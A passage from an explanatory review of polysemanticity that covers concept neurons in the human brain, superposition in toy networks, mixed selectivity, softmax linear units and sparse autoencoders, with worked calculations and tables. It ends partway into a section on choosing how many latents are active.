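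Only 19% of the units passed the test individually, compared with the 5% expected by chance. One unit that failed responded to Superman and Mr. Incredible, two obviously related superheroes. De Falco and colleagues attribute such failures to how few pictures each unit responds to. A unit with two equal responses passes only if that pair ranks in the top 5% of all pairs, so even a clear association can fail. The unit for cat and dog has the same problem, since it would reach its R of 0.8 by chance 43% of the time.

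The association also does not reliably predict what a neuron will respond to. Most neurons that respond to an actor do not respond to that actor's co-stars. A neuron that responded to one picture had about a 4% chance of also responding to a strongly associated one, compared with about 1% for a weakly associated one.

Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, repeated each picture at least 25 times, instead of six, to compare the responses more precisely. In six patients, 37 of 81 responsive units responded to several pictures. Most of these units responded about equally to all their pictures, and response strength differed significantly in only 14% of picture pairs. One unit fired for a Boeing aircraft, the inside of an aircraft cabin and Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the comedy film *Airplane!*. A later stage that received only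 this unit's spike count could not distinguish the actor from the aircraft.

Again the pictures that excited a unit tended to be associated, but there were exceptions. In eight of the 37 units, response strength did indicate which picture the patient was seeing. For six of those eight, the pictures that excited the unit were less associated with one another than with pictures that did not. These six may be real neurons that are sparse and respond to unrelated things. The evidence is weak because the association scores came from web searches and had a correlation of only 0.24 with the patients' own ratings. A patient may have had a private reason to connect two pictures with a low web score.

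De Falco and colleagues found no tendency for neurons on the same electrode to respond to associated things, so mistaking the signals of neighbouring cells for those of one neuron could make that neuron seem to respond to unrelated things. Rey and colleagues checked for this error by comparing the shapes of the electrical spikes that different pictures evoked, and found a significant difference in only five of 208 pairs. Most of the multiple responses therefore probably came from single neurons.

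### Disagreement over what the neurons group together

Researchers can agree that these neurons respond rarely but disagree about whether and how their responses are related. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025) reports neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus that respond to groups of faces with similar visual features, regardless of identity, familiarity or broad category. These neurons would look polysemantic if we measured relatedness by personal association, but not if we measured it by facial resemblance.

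Arruda and Quian Quiroga dispute this interpretation. They object that the study showed each picture only once and used a lenient criterion for a response, so many responses could be false positives. They also argue that the responses came too late to reflect visual perception, at 438 milliseconds for neurons that responded to one identity. As a counterexample, they describe a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. The objections about method are reasonable, but one neuron cannot show what most neurons do, and its response to only two of the three actors does not by itself rule out a shared visual feature.

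Experience can also change which things are related. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, taught patients to associate a person with a place that had no prior connection to them. Within a few trials, many neurons that had responded to one of the two pictures began to respond to the other. If relatedness were measured by web search, such a neuron would count as newly polysemantic, but its responses are related for the patient, who has just learned that the person and place belong together.

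A neuron's responses also depend on the task. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) studied 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Of these neurons, 33 responded to non-preferred pictures when the task required comparing those pictures with the preferred one. A response matrix recorded during such a task would show neurons responding less sparsely and to a wider mixture of pictures, even though the pictures were the same.

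The choice of pictures can alter both properties at once. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* describes an experiment that analysed a neuron's firing in real time and selected new pictures similar in meaning to those that had excited it. The responses declined gradually as the similarity in meaning decreased. The rate of decline varied between neurons and was fastest in the hippocampus. This conflicts with the nearly all-or-none responses that Rey and colleagues reported. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* suggests that the results differ because earlier studies used very varied pictures, which are good for finding responsive neurons but include few that are close in meaning to any one item.

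Suppose a neuron responds equally to all insects. In a set of 100 varied pictures that includes one insect, its S is 1 and its R is undefined. In a set of 50 insects and 50 items of clothing, its S is about 0.5 and its R is high.

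## Why do trained networks form units that serve several features?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why one unit in a trained network may serve several features: the network has too few dimensions for its features, features end up on the same unit by chance, which features occur together affects which ones share a unit, and mixed units are useful. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about whether features that share a unit should be related.

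### Too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when a network will store more features than it has dimensions. The input x is a list of n invented features. Each feature is present with probability p, in which case its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is 0. The network compresses the list into m hidden values and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

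x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

As before, the columns of W are the feature directions. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, reads the features back, b is a list of constants, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

summed over all inputs and features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network stores only the m most important features, however rare they are. Adding the ReLU makes the outcome depend on p. In a network with five features and two dimensions, when features were always present (p = 1), the two most important features each got a dimension and the network did not store the other three. When p was 0.2, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When p was 0.1, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

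The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows why the ReLU and the rarity matter. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the readout is exactly right because the ReLU sets the other feature's negative value to 0. If both are present, they cancel out and the network reads both as absent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that this code has an expected error of 2p², compared with p for a code that stores one feature and always reads the other as absent. The shared code is better if p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller. If the one-feature code guesses the other feature's average instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1/3. A purely linear readout would explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features were, so a mediocre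 score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is missing.

Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by varying p and the relative importance of one of the two features. Depending on both values, the network left that feature out, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension. The network switched sharply between these outcomes, as in phase changes in matter.

The axes of this hidden layer are arbitrary, like those of the residual stream. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. For each level of feature rarity they displayed, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

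| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature activates its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them.

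Rarer features thus produce more mixing, even though researchers often try to eliminate mixing by making activity sparser. Feature rarity, however, is a property of the data, and in this experiment the neurons became both sparser and more polysemantic as features became rarer. For example, a neuron that serves one feature with a probability of 0.5 is active on half of all inputs, while one that serves four features, each with a probability of 0.04, is active on about 15% of inputs (1 − 0.96⁴).

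The hidden ReLU isn't useful for this task, and Elhage and colleagues found that the network bypasses it when possible. They therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a ReLU. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the trend was the same. Each neuron served a single feature when p was 0.3 or more, a few were slightly mixed at 0.1, and all were highly mixed at 0.001. At intermediate values, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. These neurons would seem to have a single meaning if judged only by their strongest activations, but would look mixed at weaker ones.

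If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, adding neurons should reduce the mixing. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* reports that, among networks trained to decode 512 features, larger ones were more monosemantic, although many neurons served a single feature even before neurons outnumbered features. The more polysemantic solutions had lower loss in networks with fewer than 512 neurons, while the more monosemantic ones had lower loss above that size.

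A real network also provides some indirect evidence. In InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat and car neuron, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons than earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is because later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears instead of edges, and specific things are rarer. But the evidence is weak because later layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

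### Feature capacity

How much of a dimension does a feature get when it shares? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the dot product of two directions, which is zero if they are at right angles. The sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".

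Two opposite features in one dimension, with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane have dot products of −1/2, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 2/5. Elhage and colleagues found that capacities clustered at such fractions in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Features tended to form opposite pairs over a wide range of p. They suspect that some of this geometry is peculiar to the toy model.

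Capacity describes how features share dimensions, not how they share neurons. In the earlier example of a code rotated by 45 degrees, the cat and car features each keep a capacity of 1, even though one unit responds to both.

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited resource divided among features. Training lowers the loss most by giving capacity to whichever feature would benefit most from a little more. If each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the last, several features end up with a fraction of a dimension each. If the benefit grows instead, the best allocation gives some features a full dimension and others nothing.

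The division of dimensions among features has an exact solution for a model that must compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis k (defined without subtracting 3). A feature gets a full dimension if its importance vᵢ is above a threshold λ, and nothing if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1). Between these thresholds, it shares dimensions with other features. λ is set so that the features together use all the dimensions. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

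Suppose a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values have a fixed size and are equally likely to be positive or negative. Then k = 1/p. At p = 0.5, k is 2 and no features share. At p = 0.1, features share if their importance is between 0.22λ and λ, and at p = 0.01 the range widens to between 0.02λ and λ. Rarity again leads to sharing, though the exact threshold is specific to this model.

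The features in these models are independent numbers with no meaning, so a shortage of dimensions does not by itself make related features more likely to share a unit. Which features share a unit depends on their rarity and importance. Most pairs of features in a large collection are unrelated, so most shared units should be polysemantic.

### Collisions at initialisation

A unit can also come to serve several features even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), a preliminary report on work that Lecomte and colleagues also describe in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, traces this to the network's random initial weights. By chance, one neuron starts out slightly more sensitive to dogs than the others. Training amplifies this difference, and if something also encourages sparse activity, that neuron eventually becomes the only one that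 represents dogs. If the same neuron also happened to start with the largest weight for aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

The experiments used a network like that of Elhage and colleagues but without the constants b, and with a penalty on the total size of the hidden activities. Each input contained exactly one feature. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, while the benefit of representing a feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature depends on a single neuron.

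Two features can both keep their largest weights on the same neuron if those weights have opposite signs, because the ReLU in the readout removes the interference between them. If the signs match, each feature makes the other seem present, and at least one of them loses its place on the neuron.

With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair collides with probability 1/m. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the expected number of colliding pairs is 4,950/1,000, or about five. Half of them should have opposite signs, leaving two or three polysemantic neurons even though there are ten neurons for every feature. In general, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/4m. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed fairly closely with this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096.

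Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient remedy, since a network with 100 features would need more than 2,500 of them to bring the expected number of shared neurons below one. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests instead duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. The paper does not test this method.

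A sparsity penalty on hidden activity has opposite effects in the two toy models. Elhage and colleagues report that it easily removes superposition from their model but raises the loss. In the other model, it helps create polysemantic neurons by forcing each feature to settle on a single neuron.

The result depends on several assumptions. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that its features never occur together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall greatly, perhaps to zero, if they did. The reply in the discussion was that the result is indeed sensitive to this, but that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The mechanism also requires a hidden unit to carry one feature as a positive value and another as a negative one, which a neuron with its own ReLU can't do. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity,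 so the penalty is not essential.

If collisions are random, features that share a neuron should be no more related than any two features picked at random. A network trained from a different random start should also have different combinations of features on its shared neurons.

### Features that occur together

Features in real data are not independent. For example, fur and ears often appear in the same photograph. Elhage and colleagues simulated sets of features that are always present or absent together, and sets in which at most one feature is present at a time. Their networks used opposite directions for features that never occur together. They placed features that always occur together at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there was less. With even less room, they merged two such features, a and b, into (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between them.

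A calculation for two on-off features in one dimension shows why. The table gives the expected squared error per input when each feature is present 1% of the time. The weights are 1 and −1 for opposite directions and both 0.71 for the same direction.

| How the features occur | Leave one out | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Independently | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
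| Always together | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

Representing two features in opposite directions works perfectly if they never occur together, but is worse than leaving one out if they always do. Giving both the same direction works perfectly in the last row only because the features are either on or off. If their strengths varied separately, the network could not recover both.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set occur together. The network stored features from the same set almost at right angles to one another, and the overlap was between the sets. This suggests that features from different contexts should share dimensions, as in a hypothetical layer whose neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. If features that occur together tend to be related, this arrangement makes units polysemantic.

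However, closely related features may also be mutually exclusive. A single word, for example, rarely names two days of the week. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. In incidental interference, features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" can share dimensions because they rarely occur together. (Lecomte and colleagues use "incidental" differently, to mean an accident of initialisation.) In structural interference, features such as the days of the week may share dimensions because the model needs to represent their order and cycle. Separating the marine biology feature from the algebra feature would make the model easier to understand, but treating the days as seven unconnected features would discard useful information.

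More realistic data can also favour sharing between features that do occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to store which words appear in passages of internet text. Interference between words that often appear together could help, because evidence for one is also evidence for the other. The networks therefore arranged features by their patterns of co-occurrence and used the ReLU to prevent false positives. This differs from the earlier toy model, where features tended towards right angles. According to Shi and colleagues, clusters of correlated features form when the hidden layer is narrow or when training penalises large weights. They conclude that the effect of correlation depends on both the data and the training objective.

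Correlation also affects whether separately trained networks combine the same features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the arrangements of class features in ten networks for each kind of data. For every pair of networks, it correlates the angles between classes in one with the corresponding angles in the other.

| Correlations in the data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
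|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Within pairs of classes | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Across all classes | 0.92 | 0.80 |

When correlations linked all the classes, networks were highly consistent in which classes they placed near one another. Retraining a network from new random weights can therefore help test whether it combines features by accident. If the same combinations recur, chance collisions are an unlikely cause. But recurrence does not show that the combined features are related, since networks could just as consistently combine features that never occur together.

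Correlation may not be the right statistic in every system. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that in sparse autoencoders, how often features occur together matters, whether or not they are correlated. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) study networks with non-negative activities and a limited energy budget. They derive exact conditions under which each neuron in the best linear autoencoder represents one variable. These conditions depend roughly on whether the value of one variable limits the range of values the other can take, rather than on whether the variables are statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues use this to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, mixed information about place and reward in some experiments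 but not in others.

### Mixing as an efficient code

Engineers who design communication systems also have to fit many possible messages into a limited channel, and Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a layer of neurons as such a channel. They calculate how many dimensions per feature an ideal code would need. With p again as the probability that a feature is present, the answer is

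p + E(p)/B,

where E(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in knowing whether the feature is present, and B is the number of bits needed to describe its strength. If B is 16 and p is 0.1, the formula gives 0.13, so about 1.3 dimensions would be enough for ten features. For large B, the answer is close to p.

Marshall and Kirchner report that this formula fits the results of Elhage and colleagues well, except where the toy model settles on a robust arrangement such as opposite pairs. The fit supports the view that networks mix features to save space. But an ideal code may be hard for a network to use. The next layer has to decode its input in a single step, and Marshall and Kirchner show that for some tasks, fast algorithms almost never succeed in decoding an ideal code. According to Shi and colleagues, a layer's width must grow almost as fast as k² for one fixed linear map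 to recover any k active features. With a slower decoder that searches for a sparse solution, the width only has to grow in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors.

Real networks also need to tolerate errors. Dropout, a training method, turns off a random fraction D of the neurons in a layer on each pass. Without redundancy, the fraction of information that survives N such layers is (1 − D)ᴺ, or 33% for five layers with D = 0.2. An error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over several neurons, can keep the overall fraction at 1 − D, or 80%. Marshall and Kirchner trained an autoencoder with dropout and found that it avoided the exponential loss. Higher dropout also generally produced more redundant activity.

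Redundancy explains why a feature is spread over several neurons better than it explains why a neuron serves several features. A network could protect each feature by copying it into three dedicated neurons. Neurons would have to serve several features only if there were too few for this copying, so the argument relies on limited capacity. It also doesn't explain why related features would share a neuron, because its calculations depend on how often features occur, not on what they mean.

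### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have proposed a different benefit of mixed selectivity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. They suggest that it makes some decisions easier to compute. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) report mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions.

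Suppose an animal has to press a lever when a light is on in one context and when it is off in another. Let c be 0 or 1 for the context and s be 0 or 1 for the light, so that the animal should press only when c and s differ. A later neuron that takes a weighted sum of c and s can't make this decision. Whatever the weights, its inputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as its inputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two cases in which the animal should press can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it.

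Adding a neuron that responds to c + s does not help, because its activity is already a weighted sum of the other two neurons' activities. A neuron u that responds only when both c and s are 1 solves the problem, because c + s − 2u is 1 exactly when c and s differ. *Neural population coding*, a review, describes the general principle that nonlinear mixtures such as u add dimensions to the population's activity, which lets later areas extract more with simple weighted sums.

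Mixed selectivity is therefore not the same as polysemanticity. The neuron u depends on two variables but responds to only one combination of them, so it is sparser than a neuron for c or s alone and has a single clear meaning. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* identifies neurons like this in a navigation task, which combined short-term memory with vision and were each selective for a single type of trial. A neuron that responds to c + s is more like the cat and car neuron, since either variable can excite it. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that a mixed neuron has no meaning by itself and can be interpreted only together with other neurons. Their argument applies well to c + s but less well to u.

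If mixed neurons exist because a task requires particular combinations of features, those features should be related through the task, even if they look nothing alike. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* points out, however, that random connections and a threshold are enough to produce mixed neurons, and that mixing can also make a code more reliable. There is no reason to expect the features mixed in a random network to be related. A random network needs many more neurons than a carefully designed one, though simple learning rules can reduce the number needed.

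The benefits of random mixing depend on what fraction of neurons is active. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) varied this fraction in a model and found a trade-off between discrimination (responding differently to different stimuli) and generalisation (responding alike to noisy versions of the same stimulus). A simplified calculation shows how the trade-off arises. Suppose each neuron sums many randomly weighted inputs and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. The totals have a correlation of 0.8 for two noisy versions of a stimulus and zero for two unrelated stimuli. The table shows how many of the neurons that respond to one stimulus in a pair also respond to the other.

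| Neurons active for each stimulus | Overlap between noisy versions | Overlap between unrelated stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% | 10% |
| 1% | 38% | 1% |

Sparser activity almost completely separates the representations of unrelated stimuli, but it also separates the representations of two encounters with the same stimulus. The fruit fly represents odours with about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. According to the review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a code with one cell per odour would limit the fly to about 2,000 odours, and the fly would miss an odour whenever the cell for that odour failed to respond. The review suggests that sparse but not extremely sparse activity balances discrimination against generalisation.

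The best level of sparsity depends on the task. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* finds that sparse activity is best for sorting random stimuli into categories, because neighbouring inputs may need different outputs. Denser activity makes it easier to learn smooth relationships, such as those involved in movement control.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares a model population that mixes colour, shape and their interaction at random with one whose neurons have structured, minimal selectivity. Random mixing makes it easier to tell combinations of colour and shape apart, while minimal selectivity makes it easier to generalise from one combination to another.

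## Does making a code sparser make its units mean one thing?

If neurons are polysemantic because features share them, allowing fewer neurons to be active at once might seem like a way to reduce polysemanticity. Researchers have tried this by training language models whose own neurons are sparsely active, and by training sparse autoencoders to convert a finished model's activity into a sparser code.

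### Sparse language models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, gave the MLP layers of a language model an activation function that makes neurons compete. The function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a share that depends on all the others:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The shares add up to 1, and nearly all of the total goes to the largest inputs. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A strong signal on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, but a signal spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should make training more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

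To test the idea, raters read about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In a 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The raters judged 60 neurons per model, so this is a difference of about five neurons and could be due to chance.

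SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the layer's mean activity and divides by its standard deviation. But LayerNorm's output stays the same when a whole pattern of activity is shrunk a hundredfold, so it can bring a signal weakened by SoLU back to full strength. LayerNorm also cancels the shared sum by which SoLU divides every neuron's activity. The model therefore computes what it would with the function xᵢ exp(xᵢ), which acts on each neuron separately, without competition between them. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition survives in the smaller activations.

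The SoLU researchers later became more pessimistic about their test because it covered only strong activations. Their results are therefore good evidence that an activation function can make a neuron's strongest responses more uniform, but weak evidence that it makes the whole neuron monosemantic.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) went further in *Towards Monosemanticity*, training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This gives every input a population S of 1, the highest possible value, and rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

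Their explanation starts from the training loss of a language model, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and there are four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to divide its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that is active for both A and B gives a lower average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, because the model only ever has to divide its probability between two tokens.

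An on-off neuron conveys the most information when it is active half the time. Suppose exactly one of 100 equally likely features is present at a time, and the loss is the uncertainty, in nats, that remains about which one it is after observing the neuron. A neuron that responds to one feature gives a loss of 4.55, while a neuron that responds to any 50 of them gives 3.91. The best neuron for this loss is therefore less sparse and more polysemantic than the single-feature neuron.

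The argument holds only if there are more features than neurons. If one neuron is active at a time and there are as many neurons as features, each feature can have its own neuron. In practice, language probably has far more features than a layer has neurons.

The example also assumes that every feature predicts a different token. If A and B predicted the same token, grouping them would lower the loss to 0.35, while grouping A with C would leave it at 0.69. Training can therefore favour groups of features with similar consequences, even if they don't look alike to a person.

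Bricken and colleagues noted that squared error may not have this preference. In the example with four different tokens, the squared-error loss is 0.5 for both neurons. The researchers concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned to autoencoders trained with squared error.

Some research assumes that sparsity and monosemanticity are linked. Yan and colleagues trained models with a penalty on correlated activations and treated a rise in both properties as evidence for this link. Their proxy for sparsity was the variance of activity across units, which would quadruple if every activation doubled, while S and the Gini index would stay the same.

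### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model as it is. Its encoder reads the activity x of one layer and computes the activity of each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the list of weights with which latent i reads the layer, and cᵢ is a constant. The decoder then rebuilds the layer's activity as a weighted sum of directions:

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

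Each direction dᵢ has length 1. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long. Training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its strength. A top-k autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each input. The average number of active latents is called L0. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with the penalty on 8 billion patterns of activity from the 512 MLP neurons of a small language model. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

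Sparsity is essential when there are more latents than dimensions, because many different codes rebuild the same activity. For example, a layer might have two units and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every latent doesn't change the rebuilt activity. The codes (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 1, 1) therefore rebuild the layer's activity exactly, with sparsity penalties of λ, 2.5λ and 4λ. If features are rare, the first code is the most plausible, and minimizing the penalty selects it.

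But neither term measures whether the inputs that activate a latent are related. The loss, like the measures of sparsity, depends only on patterns of activity and not on what the inputs are.

### Why merging features can be cheaper

Suppose features A and B always occur together, each with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. Two separate latents reconstruct them perfectly with a total activity of 2. A single latent that points halfway between A and B also reconstructs them perfectly, with an activity of √2 (about 1.41). The merged latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, and under a top-k rule it uses one of the k allowed active latents instead of two.

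The incentive remains even if the two features sometimes occur apart. It therefore doesn't depend on features that never occur apart, which one could argue are really one feature. Suppose A and B occur together on 10% of inputs, each occurs alone on 2%, and an equally strong feature C occurs alone on 15%. The "A with B" latent is active only when both A and B are present.

| Latents | Average number active | Average squared error |
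|---|---|---|
| B; C | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| A with B; C | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| A; B; C | 0.39 | 0 |
| A with B; A without B; B without A; C | 0.29 | 0 |

With only two latents, merging A and B gives a lower error and fewer active latents than leaving A out. Three latents are enough to represent each feature separately without error. Adding a fourth latent for the combination of A and B keeps the error at zero and reduces the number of active latents. A larger dictionary (the set of latents) therefore does not remove the incentive to merge.

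*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (May 2026) derives conditions for cases like these. With three features, two latents and no limit on how many may be active, they imply that merging A and B is better than omitting A if A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B. In the example, A is present in 10 of every 12 such inputs.

Common features can satisfy this rule without being correlated. For example, three independent features satisfy it if each is present on 90% of inputs. But a rare feature A can accompany B more than half the time only if the two are strongly correlated.

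More generally, the paper describes a trade-off among rate (L0), distortion (reconstruction error) and polysemanticity. Polysemanticity is 1 minus the largest squared cosine between a latent's direction and any true feature's direction, averaged over latents. A latent that mixes two orthogonal features equally scores 0.5, and one that mixes three equally scores 0.67.

The central theorem is that requiring lower polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest achievable rate or distortion, because an extra requirement leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from. Requiring monosemanticity does not necessarily increase either one, since the best autoencoder may already be monosemantic.

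The paper's calculation assumes that features are on or off and at right angles to one another, and that each latent reads and writes whole features. Under these assumptions, a monosemantic autoencoder's rate and distortion add up to the average number of features present. In the table, they add up to 0.39 for both dictionaries without a merged latent and 0.29 for both with one. The paper also reports experiments with top-k autoencoders trained on 20 artificial features in six dimensions, where forcing the latents to be less mixed made rate or distortion worse.

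This definition of polysemanticity does not depend on whether the features are related. Features that often occur together may well be related, so some merged latents would count as monosemantic under a measure of relatedness. The theory shows that sparsity can work against having one latent per feature, but not that the features in a merged latent are unrelated.

### Testing common scores against the trade-off

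*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff* also proposes a way to test measures of polysemanticity without knowing the true features. If one autoencoder has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, it should score as more polysemantic on a valid measure. Random scores would get half of such pairs wrong.

The paper applied this test to nine widely used scores on autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. The score based on a language model's written descriptions of latents got 89% of pairs wrong for top-k autoencoders and 99% for ReLU ones. The score based on how well a few latents predict a concept did best for top-k autoencoders, getting 35% wrong, but it got 71% wrong for ReLU ones. Eight of the nine scores did worse than chance for ReLU autoencoders.

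The paper concludes that no common score clearly tracks polysemanticity, but there is another explanation for its results. The theorem concerns the best achievable autoencoders, while the test compares particular trained ones. For a given size and training method, lowering L0 normally raises the error. One autoencoder can therefore have both lower L0 and lower error than another only if it differs in some other way, such as having more latents or better training, and that difference might also make it more monosemantic. In that case, an accurate score would fail the test. The finding that eight quite different scores err in the same direction fits this explanation at least as well.

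### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower units in a larger network or dictionary replace one broad unit. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their SoLU models, where a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model became separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one. A neuron for the character "3" in hexadecimal is active less often than one for all hexadecimal text, so it is sparser, but both have a single meaning. The better choice depends on how finely one wants to divide concepts.

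Feature absorption is a more serious problem. A latent that seems to detect a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that contain it, because a more specific latent activates instead. The last row of the table of merged features shows why training can favour this. The "A without B" latent writes A's direction but is inactive whenever B is present, which is most of the time that A occurs.

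*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives an example from a top-k autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. One latent was active on 77% of tokens starting with "s", and 76% of the tokens that activated it started with "s". It missed 682 test tokens, of which 486 met the standard criterion for absorption. In 306 of those 486 cases, a single other latent was active instead. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController".

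The study's 7,067 absorbing latents do not fit the usual description of absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one that contains it. None of them was active mainly where the general latent was, and about half of the tokens that activated them did not start with the relevant letter. Many responded to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

Measures of sparsity and relatedness can both miss absorption. Suppose a latent responds to tokens that start with "s", except in many words that have a latent of their own. It is sparser than a perfect detector of "s", and its responses are just as closely related. It therefore scores well on both measures, but when it is inactive, the token may still start with "s".

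### Choosing how many latents are active

The balance between these faults depends strongly on L0. The table gives averages over the 26 letters for four top-k autoencoders in *A Geometric View*. For each letter, the paper uses the latent whose reading weights best match a linear probe for that letter.

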